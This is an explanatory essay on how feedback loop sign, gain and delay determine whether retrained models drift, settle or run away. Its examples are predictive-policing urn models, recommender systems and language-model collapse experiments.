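# Reinforcing and balancing feedback loops in models retrained on their own outputs: which loops cause runaway drift

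## Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and the arithmetic of retraining

System dynamics is the study of how feedback shapes a system's behaviour over time. The engineer Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out the approach in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*, and modellers have since applied it to companies, cities, epidemics and the world economy. Its central idea is the feedback loop, in which a change in one quantity affects other quantities that in turn affect the first. In a reinforcing loop (positive feedback), the returning effect has the same sign as the original change and adds to it, while in a balancing loop (negative feedback) it has the opposite sign and counteracts the change.

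Developers of machine-learning models create this kind of loop whenever they retrain. They train and release a model, collect its outputs or people's responses to it, and train the next model partly on that data. Each cycle is called a round, or generation. Because the first model helped to make the data, its quirks can appear in the second. Later models may drift, meaning that their behaviour moves away from its starting point or from the real data. Their outputs may narrow, with the rare kinds disappearing first. Or the system may correct itself, with the deviation fading over the following rounds. System dynamics seems to offer an easy way to predict which of these will happen, by drawing the loop and finding its sign. Some simple arithmetic shows how much the sign can predict.

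### Stocks, links and signs

*Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) says that every system consists of only two kinds of variable, stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. The text a company keeps for training is a stock, and the text it adds each month is a flow.

Modellers draw a causal link between two quantities as an arrow with a sign, called its polarity. The sign is positive if raising the first quantity leaves the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and negative if it leaves the second lower. A loop's polarity is reinforcing if the loop has an even number of negative links (including zero), and balancing if it has an odd number.

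A bank balance that earns interest is the usual example of a reinforcing loop. At 5% a year, a balance of 1,000 earns 50 in the first year, and the resulting 1,050 earns 52.50 in the second. Each interest payment increases the balance and so the next payment, and the balance doubles in a little over fourteen years. Reinforcing loops can also push downwards. The Systems Thinker's *Reinforcing and Balancing Loops*, an article for managers, describes how a supervisor's response can push an employee's performance up or down through the same loop.

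A thermostat is the usual example of a balancing loop. If it is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 16, and the heating closes half the remaining gap every ten minutes, the room warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. As the room warms, the gap shrinks and the heating supplies less heat. The loop is balancing because it has one negative link, from temperature to gap.

In *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a chapter of *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows (2008) gave the standard lesson that a balancing loop approaches or holds an equilibrium and a reinforcing loop generates exponential growth. People tend to remember only that part. She added that the two linked together can produce growth, decay or equilibrium, and that with delays they may oscillate. *Places to Intervene in a System* (Meadows, 1999), her earlier list of the points at which one can change a system, has separate entries for the strength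 of balancing loops and the gain around reinforcing ones, so she plainly thought that a loop's strength mattered as well as its sign.

### One number per round

The retraining cycle has an equally small model. Let x measure one trait of the current model, say the warmth of its tone on a scale where zero is neutral. The same trait in the next round is then

x(next) = s + b·x

Here s is the contribution of outside data, such as fresh human text, whose content does not depend on the model. The loop gain, b, is how much of a deviation in this round's model reappears in the next. If b is 0.5, a model that is one point too warm is followed by one that is half a point too warm. This equation greatly simplifies a training pipeline, but Hardt (2026) builds a general theory of retraining on it in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

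If x comes to rest, x(next) equals x, and a line of algebra puts the resting point at s/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by b. Everything else follows from this. With s fixed at 1 and x starting from 0, six values of b give six quite different histories:

| Loop gain b | x in the first four rounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | settles at 2 |
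| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | climbs by 1 every round |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | runs away |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | settles at about 0.67, alternating above and below |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | swings ever wider |

A loop with a positive b is reinforcing by definition, because a deviation comes back with the same sign. Yet x settles at gains of 0.5 and 0.9, so the sign of b alone is not enough to predict how x will behave. At a gain of 0.5, half of the original deviation comes back, then a quarter, then an eighth, and it dies away.

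A loop can settle and still give a bad result. In this example, x would settle at 1 with a gain of zero. With a gain of 0.9 it settles at 10, taking about seven rounds to cover half the distance. A developer watching this would reasonably call it drift, but it isn't runaway. In a runaway loop, a deviation grows from round to round until a hard limit or something outside the loop stops it.

At a gain of exactly 1, nothing brings x back after a disturbance. If s is also zero, x stays where it is until something disturbs it. Training on a finite sample adds a small random error in every round, and if these errors are independent, their typical total at a gain of 1 grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, it is ten times the error of a single round. At a gain of 0.9, the typical total levels off at about 2.3 times the error of a single round.

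When the gain is above 1, the loop behaves like the bank balance. After 20 rounds, x is about 57 with a gain of 1.1, 20 with a gain of 1, and just under 9 with a gain of 0.9. After only four rounds, though, the values are 4.64, 4 and 3.44, and noisy measurement could easily hide differences that small. Someone with four generations of a model may therefore be unable to tell whether the loop will settle.

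Negative gains give balancing loops. With a gain of −0.5, each deviation comes back reversed and halved, so x alternates around its resting point and converges on it. With a gain of −1.2, each deviation comes back reversed and 20% larger, so the loop overcorrects every time and x diverges.

The recursion follows only one number, x. If x is an average, it can stay the same while the model's answers narrow. For example, a model may keep the same average warmth while it loses both its warmest and its coldest answers. The recursion can capture narrowing only if x measures the variety of answers.

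### Why a reinforcing loop can settle

Subtracting the old x from both sides of the recursion gives the change from one round to the next:

change = s + b·x − x = s + (b − 1)·x

The middle expression contains two loops. The first is a balancing loop of strength 1, because developers discard the old model and so remove all of x. The second arises because the old model influences the new data, which puts b·x back. This loop is reinforcing whenever b is positive. If b is below 1, the first loop removes more than the second puts back.

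Here retraining parts company with the bank account. A bank keeps last year's balance and adds the interest to it, so even a 5% loop produces growth without end. Intuitions formed on savings and compound interest therefore mislead when the old stock gets thrown out each round. (Sometimes developers throw out only part of it. If they start the next model from the weights of the old one, the numbers it learned in training, some of the old behaviour survives without passing through any data, and b has to include that share.)

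The vocabulary comes from George Richardson, a system dynamicist at the University at Albany. His 1984 paper, *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, defines the polarity of a loop with one stock as the sign of the derivative of the stock's rate of change with respect to the stock itself. The polarity is positive if a slight rise in the stock raises its rate of change, and negative if it lowers it. For the bank balance, the rate is 0.05·x, so the derivative is +0.05. For the thermostat, the rate is the gap divided by an adjustment time T, so the derivative is −1/T. When several loops act on the same stock, the sign of the derivative of the net rate is what Richardson called the dominant polarity, and the dominant loop is the one that determines the direction of change. The retraining equation has the derivative b − 1, so its dominant polarity is negative when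 the gain is below 1 and positive when it is above 1.

Richardson's example is the consumption multiplier, which economists have used since the 1930s. A government spends a sum, people earn it and spend a fraction c of their income, and that spending becomes somebody else's income. The derivative is (c − 1)/T, where T is the time over which people average their income. This is the retraining equation with c in place of b. If people spend nine tenths of what they earn, one unit of government spending eventually supports ten units of income, and income then stops growing. The usual description was "a positive loop with gain less than one". On Richardson's analysis, there are two loops, and the balancing loop is stronger for any sensible value of c.

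The cybernetician Ross Ashby noticed in 1956 that if each of two quantities becomes half of the other at every step, the loop is positive but both quantities shrink toward zero. He took this as evidence that feedback was an inadequate tool for understanding complex systems. Alan Graham proposed in 1977 to call a loop positive only if its gain exceeds 1. The choice between Graham's definition and Richardson's matters little, since both put the boundary in the same place. But a modeller who only counts minus signs on a diagram will call a loop reinforcing whether its gain is 0.5 or 1.1.

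Dominant polarity explains only one of the two anomalies. At a gain of −1.2 the derivative is −2.2, which is negative, yet x still diverges. Richardson worked in continuous time, where a correction weakens smoothly as the gap closes. Retraining proceeds in steps, so a correction 2.2 times as large as the deviation takes full effect before the next measurement. For x to converge in steps, the correction must also be smaller than twice the deviation, so the gain must be between −1 and 1.

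Real gains do not stay constant. In the recursion, b is fixed, and *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, Richardson's later account of Forrester's methods, stresses that the dominant loop can never change in a linear system of this kind. In a nonlinear system it can. For example, a population that grows by 20% a year when small and stops growing at 100 has a rate of change of 0.2·x·(1 − x/100). The derivative of that rate with respect to x is positive below 50 and negative above, so the reinforcing loop of births dominates until the population reaches 50, and the balancing loop of crowding dominates after that. A verbal habit in a language model could likewise run away at first, spreading with a gain above 1 while it is rare, then slow as it approaches the point where every answer contains it.

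### Corrections that arrive late

A delay is the time between a change and its effect further round the loop. Sterman (2001) reports in *System Dynamics Modeling* that delays make feedback systems unstable and more prone to oscillate, and that people commonly ignore them even when told exactly how long they are. His example is the Beer Distribution Game, a board game about a supply chain in which each player has one customer and one supplier. Players can learn the rules in fifteen minutes, but they still produce wild swings in stock levels, and their average costs are ten times higher than necessary.

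Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. Let d be a model's deviation from its target, and suppose that in each round of retraining the developers apply a correction of 1.2 times the deviation they measure. If they measure the current model, the next deviation is d − 1.2·d, or −0.2·d. A deviation of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and is soon negligible.

Now suppose they apply the same correction one round late, subtracting 1.2 times the previous round's deviation. Starting from a deviation of 1 with none before it, the sequence runs 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91. The first correction brings the deviation to −0.2, but the next round still subtracts 1.2 for the earlier deviation of 1, which pushes it to −1.4. The swings keep growing, with successive peaks of 1.4, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.3 on alternating sides of the target.

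The correction has the same sign and strength as before. An immediate correction settles at any strength below 2, while one that comes a round late settles only below 1. Delays of this length are easy to imagine in practice, because complaints about one version of a chatbot take time to gather and turn into training data. The version finally trained on them may have a different fault, or none.

### Warnings from system dynamicists

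Feedback loops are usually presented in causal-loop diagrams, which connect words with signed arrows. Some of the sharpest criticism of these diagrams comes from within the field. In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson (1997) attacked the fashion for labelling a link "S" if the second variable moves in the same direction as the first and "O" if it moves in the opposite direction. His example was an epidemic, in which infection moves people from a susceptible stock to a sick stock. When the infection rate falls late in the outbreak, the "O" label implies that the number of susceptible people should rise, but it continues to fall, only more slowly.

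Every complete loop contains a stock, so it has at least one link that such labels describe wrongly. Richardson had already made this criticism in a 1976 paper, which the *System Dynamics Review* reprinted in 1986. He proposed returning to plus and minus signs, which readers can take to mean "adds to" and "subtracts from". *The Systems Thinker* had helped spread the letters, but its later article *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* recommended the signs and referred readers to Richardson.

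It is easy to make the same mistake with training data. If a company adds less machine-written text to its archive this year than last, the amount of machine-written text in the archive still goes up. Whether its share also goes up depends on how much human-written text is added in the same period, and an arrow labelled only with a letter doesn't show that amount.

In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht (2007) found that his business students in Chile strongly preferred the simple "same direction" reading of a link to the correct one, which compares the outcome with what would otherwise have happened. The correct definition solves the problem Richardson identified, but in Schaffernicht's view causal-loop diagrams still do not distinguish stocks from flows or show that an effect builds up gradually. He argued that where several loops interact, even the most expert modeller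 cannot explain the behaviour without a simulation. He concluded that only experienced modellers should use the diagrams and that teachers should give them up altogether.

That seems too severe for a loop with one stock, where the sign, gain and delay together determine the behaviour, but it is harder to dismiss for anything larger. Forrester wrote that nobody could predict the behaviour of his own five-stock model of the world economy from its diagram or its equations. He also recalled adding a perfect and costless job-training programme to a model of a city. Unemployment in the model went up, and he needed a day to find out why. Employers had stopped doing their own training, the extra skilled workers had pushed others back into the unskilled pool, and the programme had attracted unemployed people from other cities. Finding the dominant loop in models of that size takes dedicated numerical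 tools.

Outsiders can often work out the sign of a deployed AI model's retraining loop but seldom know its gain, so it is tempting to stop at the diagram. The sign alone gives a naive prediction that a model in a reinforcing loop will run away and a model in a balancing loop will correct itself. This prediction is easy to test by taking a system with a record of several rounds, drawing its loop with signs, and comparing the prediction with what the model did.

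## Police patrols and recommended videos: predictions that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past incident records to estimate where crime will occur, and police departments use the estimates to decide where to patrol. Officers record the crimes they find on patrol, so more records in an area lead to more patrols there, which lead to more records. This loop has no negative links, so it is reinforcing, and the naive prediction is that patrols will concentrate in one area until the others have none.

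### An urn that allocates patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and each ball stands for a recorded incident. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded incidents and the chance that A gets the next day's patrol. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate of the area visited, which is a favourable assumption for the software.

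If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols should be split equally between them, but the urn settles at a random split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so about one run in ten ends with more than 95% of patrols in one of the two identical areas. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the split stays close to 62–38, so the old records continue to influence where patrols go, regardless of how those records were produced.

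This happens because the ratio of finds in B to finds in A is, on average, the ratio of patrols times the ratio of crime rates. If the crime rates are equal, the new data reproduces any imbalance in patrols in full, so the loop gain is 1. Nothing pulls B's share of patrols back towards one half, and it settles only because each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills.

If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the ratio of finds in B to finds in A in each batch is 1.1 times the current ratio of patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols then tends to 100% if the process runs forever, but the approach can be very slow. Leaving chance aside, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour reaches the correct split, 52.4% for B, when it holds about 545 balls. B's share keeps rising after that but is only 61% at 26,000 balls, so a department with a loop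 like this might see nothing odd for years.

The urn converges faster when the areas differ more and when old data is discarded sooner. The team ran it on figures for Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Estimated drug use came to 3.69 incidents a day in the area with the most police records and 2.82 in the area with the second most, so a department that allocated patrols in proportion to drug use would send 56.7% of them to the first. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first area. It did the same when the second area was chosen at random and had only seven past incidents, although a proportionate split would have given the first area 61.0% of patrols.

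The team also retrained PredPol's own algorithm daily on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 simulated years, its patrol shares swung widely from run to run and did not converge on the proportionate figure. The algorithm therefore failed, but without the clean runaway seen in the urn model. The crimes in all these runs were simulated too, and no real department followed the resulting patrol orders.

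### Residents' calls and discarded finds

Residents also call the police about crimes in both areas, wherever the officer is. If these calls do not depend on patrols, they are outside data. Giving them the same weight as crimes found on patrol keeps the urn model from sending all patrols to one area. By the team's formula, the busiest Oakland area ends up with about 60% of patrols, compared with its proportionate share of 56.7%.

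Ensign and colleagues stressed that an error remains. The size of the improvement seems at least as notable, since the loop through the crimes the officer finds is still reinforcing. But the improvement depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate, and the team pointed to considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

Their own correction filters which discovered crimes enter the data. When an officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A. The department then records 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, recorded crimes from A make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of all crimes found, and those from B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the new records are split evenly despite the uneven patrols. If crime rates differ, the ratio of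 new records matches the ratio of crime rates, whatever the current patrol allocation.

The correction adds a balancing loop exactly as strong as the reinforcing one. More patrols in an area still produce more finds, but the department then discards a larger fraction of them, so the gain on the patrol ratio falls to zero. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea when they give less weight to people who were more likely to enter the sample. The corrected urn converged on the proportionate shares. PredPol, with the same filter on its inputs and no change to its internal workings, fluctuated around those shares with a good deal of noise. But the filter keeps very few records when nearly all patrols go to one place, so a badly skewed system would recover slowly.

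### How much influence retraining can tolerate

A video platform also has a reinforcing loop. It predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions most prominently. Prominence raises actual watch time, which becomes the data for the next model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes other reinforcing loops on such platforms. For example, a group of users that gets poor recommendations engages less, so it supplies less of the data that would improve its recommendations.

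Predictions that change what they predict have had their own mathematical theory since Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave them that name. In their framework, each model produces its own distribution of data when deployed. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it has produced returns the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

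ε < γ/β

Here ε is the model's influence, meaning how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises, and γ is its curvature, or how steeply it rises away from the best model. The third quantity, β, is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. Curvature matters because when the loss is nearly flat, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way. In one of the paper's examples, the loss has no curvature, and retraining flips the model between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weak its influence is.

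The ratio εβ/γ is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. For ordinary squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the influence, ε, be below 1. This condition does not depend on the loop's polarity, because ε measures how far the data move but not in which direction. In another example, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. This loop is balancing, but retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever because the outcome jumps at the threshold, where the influence has no upper limit.

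A stable model may still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes cases where the only stable model is the worst, judged by its error on the data it produces. Similarly, if every ball in the policing urn is red, all patrols go to A and all finds come from A, so the records fully confirm the allocation.

Above the threshold, neither retraining nor any other method is likely to find a stable model efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that problem and doubt that one exists. Finding a stable model remains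 this hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Any method that learns only by retraining and looking at the result may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst cases, built from models with many interacting parameters. With a single number x, anyone who knows s and b can calculate the stable point directly. The proof rules out a general method, but it does not show that a typical strong loop runs away.

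Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. If a developer picks at random among the successive models produced by a suitable learning method, the mixture becomes stable however strongly the predictions influence the data. Suitable methods include gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, and in many cases retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch. The mixture is stable in the sense that no fixed model would have done better on the data it produced. Those data could still be badly skewed, as with the urn.

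### Hardt's stable signals

Hardt dealt with strong influence by assuming more about the data. Suppose a video's average watch time follows the retraining equation, s + b·x, where x is now the predicted watch time. He calls s, the outside contribution from things such as the video's quality, the stable signal. Deployment may change how often each kind of video appears in the data by any amount, as long as no kind disappears entirely.

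His first remedy is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large predictions to the training objective. With squared error and a penalty of p times the squared prediction, the best prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + p, so

x(next) = (s + b·x)/(1 + p)

The penalty reduces the effective gain from b to b/(1 + p), so retraining converges whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + p. Regularisation, normally used to stop a model from fitting noise in its training sample, here weakens a feedback loop.

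Take a video with s = 1 on a platform with a gain of 1.5, and start from a prediction of zero:

| Penalty p | Predictions in the first four rounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | runs away |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | settles at 2 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.38, 0.39 | settles at 0.4 |

A better video with s = 2 would have exactly twice the prediction in every cell, so the model ranks the two videos correctly. But the predicted amounts depend on the penalty the developer chose, and they are wrong as forecasts. With a penalty of 1, the prediction for the video with s = 1 settles at 2, while its actual watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

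Anagnostides and colleagues warned that extra regularisation can destroy meaningful equilibria, and it does change this one. Without a penalty, the stable point is s/(1 − b), which is −2 for the first video and −4 for the better one. A platform that somehow reached this point would rank the better video below the other, so losing this equilibrium matters little.

The second remedy is normalisation, in which the developer rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, leaving their proportions unchanged. Hardt pictures the predictions as an arrow whose direction gives the relative scores. He proved that for any positive gain b, however large, the arrow turns towards the stable signal unless it starts out pointing in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the arrow and the signal by at most b/(a + b), where a is the strength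 of the signal.

For example, suppose two videos have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the first model swaps them. The signal has strength 1 and the gain is 9. Retraining gives 0.8 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.2 for the first video and 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.8 for the second, which rescale to about 0.62 and 0.78. The order is still wrong, but the scores are closer together. The angle between the model's scores and the true scores shrinks by roughly a tenth each round, and the seventh retraining puts the better video first.

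Without rescaling, the initial mistake would stay in the ranking for good. The predictions would grow about ninefold each round, while quality would add the same small amount as before. Rescaling keeps the model's own contribution at a constant size, so the small effect of quality can accumulate. Very strong feedback still delays the correction. If the gain were 99 instead of 9, the two videos would need about 70 rounds to change places.

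Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on generated text, and shows that two successive retrainings are enough to estimate b.

### Where the guarantees stop

Both remedies recover the direction of the signal but not its magnitude. That is enough for a platform that mainly needs to rank videos. A bank that sets interest rates from predicted default risk needs the actual numbers, and so does a police department that wants to split its patrols 57–43.

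Even the order is preserved for certain only if every item has the same gain. With a penalty of p = 1, a video with s = 1 and a gain of 1.5 settles at 2, while one with s = 1.5 and a gain of 0.5 settles at 1. The worse video ranks higher because its audience responds more to prominence. Hardt's formulas allow gains to vary between items, and retraining still converges if the largest gain is below 1 + p, but the result no longer ranks videos by quality.

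The main theorems also treat each round's data as unlimited, though Hardt has a version for linear models with squared error that learns from one example at a time. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, showed that plain retraining with the same finite sample size in every round never settles exactly, even with a gain below 1. Sampling errors keep moving the model around the stable point. Increasing the sample size each round removes this movement, as does an increasingly heavy penalty on changes from one model to the next.

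Finally, the main results assume a fixed signal, but tastes and catalogues change. Hardt shows that if the signal keeps changing, the effect of a retrained model's starting point still fades, but the model may never settle. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, studied this case by mixing model-influenced data with outside data that may change over time. If half of each round's data comes from outside, retraining can tolerate twice as much model influence as it could with no outside data. If nine tenths does, it can tolerate ten times as much. The retrained model closely follows a slowly changing world but can fall far behind a quickly changing one.

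### What happens to viewers' tastes

The most serious objection to applying Hardt's result to recommenders is that there may be no stable signal, because recommendations change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls each time they pass it over. As with the bank balance, each change adds to what is already there. Under mild conditions, interest in any item that the system keeps showing eventually becomes extreme. This happens fastest when an accurate model always shows the current favourites, and slowly when recommendations are random. Only a steadily growing supply of new items can prevent it. However, the runaway follows from the model's assumption about how users' interests change, and the paper has no data from real users to support that assumption.

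In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real Amazon purchases and music-listening histories from Last.fm to simulate users and regularly retrained recommenders. The variety of what each simulated user consumed fell over time with every type of recommender tested. Making users follow recommendations more often changed the level of variety but not the downward trend.

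That result doesn't show that loop strength is unimportant, because turning the recommender down left a second reinforcing loop in place. When the simulated users ignored the recommender, 80% of the items they considered were either generally popular or ones they had often chosen before.

Evidence from real platforms is inconclusive. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and described the field's findings as often incongruent. Some experiments find that recommendations narrow what people consume, while others find that they broaden it. Simulations depend on strong assumptions, and outside researchers rarely get the access to users and algorithms needed for controlled experiments.

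Patrol and watch-time predictions reinforce themselves, as the sign of their feedback loops indicates. But the sign doesn't determine whether an urn model sends every patrol to one Oakland area, 60% of them or the proportionate 57%. That depends on the strength of the loop and on whether anyone corrected for where the police had looked.

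## A language model trained only on its own text

Retraining a language model only on its own text is closely analogous to the policing urn. Each model generates all the training text for the next. If a phrase is more common in one round's text, the next model gives it a higher probability and so produces it more often. This loop has no negative links, so it is reinforcing, and one would naively expect common phrases to displace nearly all the rare ones.

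The best-known experiment seems to confirm this. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper in *Nature*, made the term "model collapse" famous. In early collapse, as they define it, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety. (Other researchers define the term differently.)

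### Nine rounds with OPT-125m

The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new text. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They did this for nine rounds and ran the whole experiment five times. The prompts always came from the real articles, so every round still used some human text.

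Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 34, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 on Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Shumailov and colleagues report that when later rounds used no original data, performance fell by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, because the scale on their graph runs from 35 to 60. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor. Even the worst models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

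The sample outputs look worse than one would expect from these scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on Perpendicular Revival churches. The next model wrote about St Peter's Basilica, which it placed in both Rome and Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

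More of the text now consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but a growing amount was text the first model would never have produced. To test whether repeated phrases were the cause, the team added a repetition penalty. This made the later models worse, with perplexity about double the original. In system dynamics terms, the penalty is a balancing loop within each text, since using a word makes it less likely to appear again, but it doesn't restore what earlier rounds have lost.

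### Clinical notes and a larger model

OPT-125m was tiny even in 2024. In January 2026, He, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical records in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model about the same size as OPT-125m, and Qwen3-8B, a much newer Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. Every round started from the same original weights, so one model could influence the next only through the text it wrote.

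GPT-2 was first trained on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. After four rounds of training on its own reports, its vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample. Using real X-rays in every round did not prevent a similar decline in another model, which generated reports from the images and was trained on generated reports. Its vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94, and the rate at which it reported "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality rose from 13% to 40%.

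Qwen3-8B behaved differently. Trained on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, it went from 11,195 distinct words to 37,456. But terms for classifying types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and most of the new words had nothing to do with the patients. Anyone who measured variety by counting words would have concluded that the model was improving. (The researchers sampled with a mild repetition penalty, which may explain part of the growth.)

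These models clearly deteriorated, and several of them narrowed as the naive prediction said they would. But a loop can narrow without amplifying anything.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest version of the experiment replaces the language model with a bell curve. The first curve has a variance of 1 (variance is the usual measure of spread). Each round consists of drawing 100 numbers from the current curve, estimating their mean and variance, and using those values for the next curve. The variance estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, because it divides the sum of squared deviations by 99 instead of 100.

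Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that typically differs from 1 by about 14%. Because the factor averages exactly 1, the average variance over many runs stays at 1 however long the process continues. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance of an individual run goes to zero with probability 1.

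Both statements are true because the factors multiply. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% gives 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98, so a run loses about 2% over the two rounds even though neither estimate was biased. In logarithms, the average step is −0.0101. A typical run therefore loses about 1% of its remaining variance per round:

| Rounds | Average variance over all runs | Median variance | Runs with variance above 1 |
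|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 41% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 1% |

A few very wide runs keep the average up. After 100 rounds, one run in twenty has a variance above 3.8. The centre of the curve also wanders by about a tenth of the curve's current width each round, so it slows only as the curve narrows.

The variance shrinks more slowly when the samples are larger. With n samples, the median variance falls to about 37% of its starting value after roughly n rounds, so with a million samples it would take about a million rounds. Suresh and colleagues concluded that forgetting is slow in simple models of this kind if the samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal.

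### Lost words and lost genes

Once the variance reaches zero, it stays there, because a curve fitted to identical samples has no width and can only produce more identical samples. Words can disappear permanently in the same way. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that records only how often each word occurs and draws a new text of fixed length from those frequencies in every round. If a word is missing from one text, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never appears again.

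A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of being missing from the next text. By the paper's formula, a word that occurs ten times in the original has about an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds and an 18% chance of surviving a hundred. Rare words therefore disappear first, although nothing in the process favours common ones.

Population geneticists use the same equation for gene variants in a population of fixed size, where each generation's gene copies are a random draw from the previous generation's. A small population loses variants this way even if none of them helps or harms its carriers. A variant that starts with 20% of the copies has a 20% chance of eventually replacing all the others and an 80% chance of disappearing. Geneticists distinguish this random loss from natural selection, in which a variant spreads because it gives its carriers an advantage.

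### A gain of exactly 1

If the fitting is perfect and the sample infinite, each estimate is exactly right, so each new curve has the same variance as the last, whether that is 1 or 0.5. Any deviation is passed on unchanged, so the loop gain is exactly 1 and the curve stays the same from one generation to the next.

The narrowing therefore comes from noise and the lack of any force pulling the variance back to 1, not from a dominant reinforcing loop. It also slows over time, because the typical bell curve loses 1% of its remaining variance each round, whereas the deviation in a runaway loop grows by a larger amount every round.

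The policing urn also has a gain of 1 when crime rates are equal, but it settles at a random split because the old records stay in the urn. In these retraining experiments, each round's text replaces the previous round's, so the noise does not shrink over time.

### Sampling that favours likely outputs

Developers rarely sample from a model's learned probabilities unchanged. They usually adjust them by raising each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescaling them to add up to 1. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) show in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, a lower one widens the gaps between them, and a higher one evens them out.

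A model that chooses between two wordings, A and B, with probabilities of 60% and 40% will write A 62.4% of the time at a temperature of 0.8. If each later model learns the previous model's output share perfectly and also samples at 0.8, A's share rises to 65.3%, 68.8% and 72.9% over the next three rounds, and to about 98% by the tenth. This drift occurs even with an infinite sample and perfect fitting.

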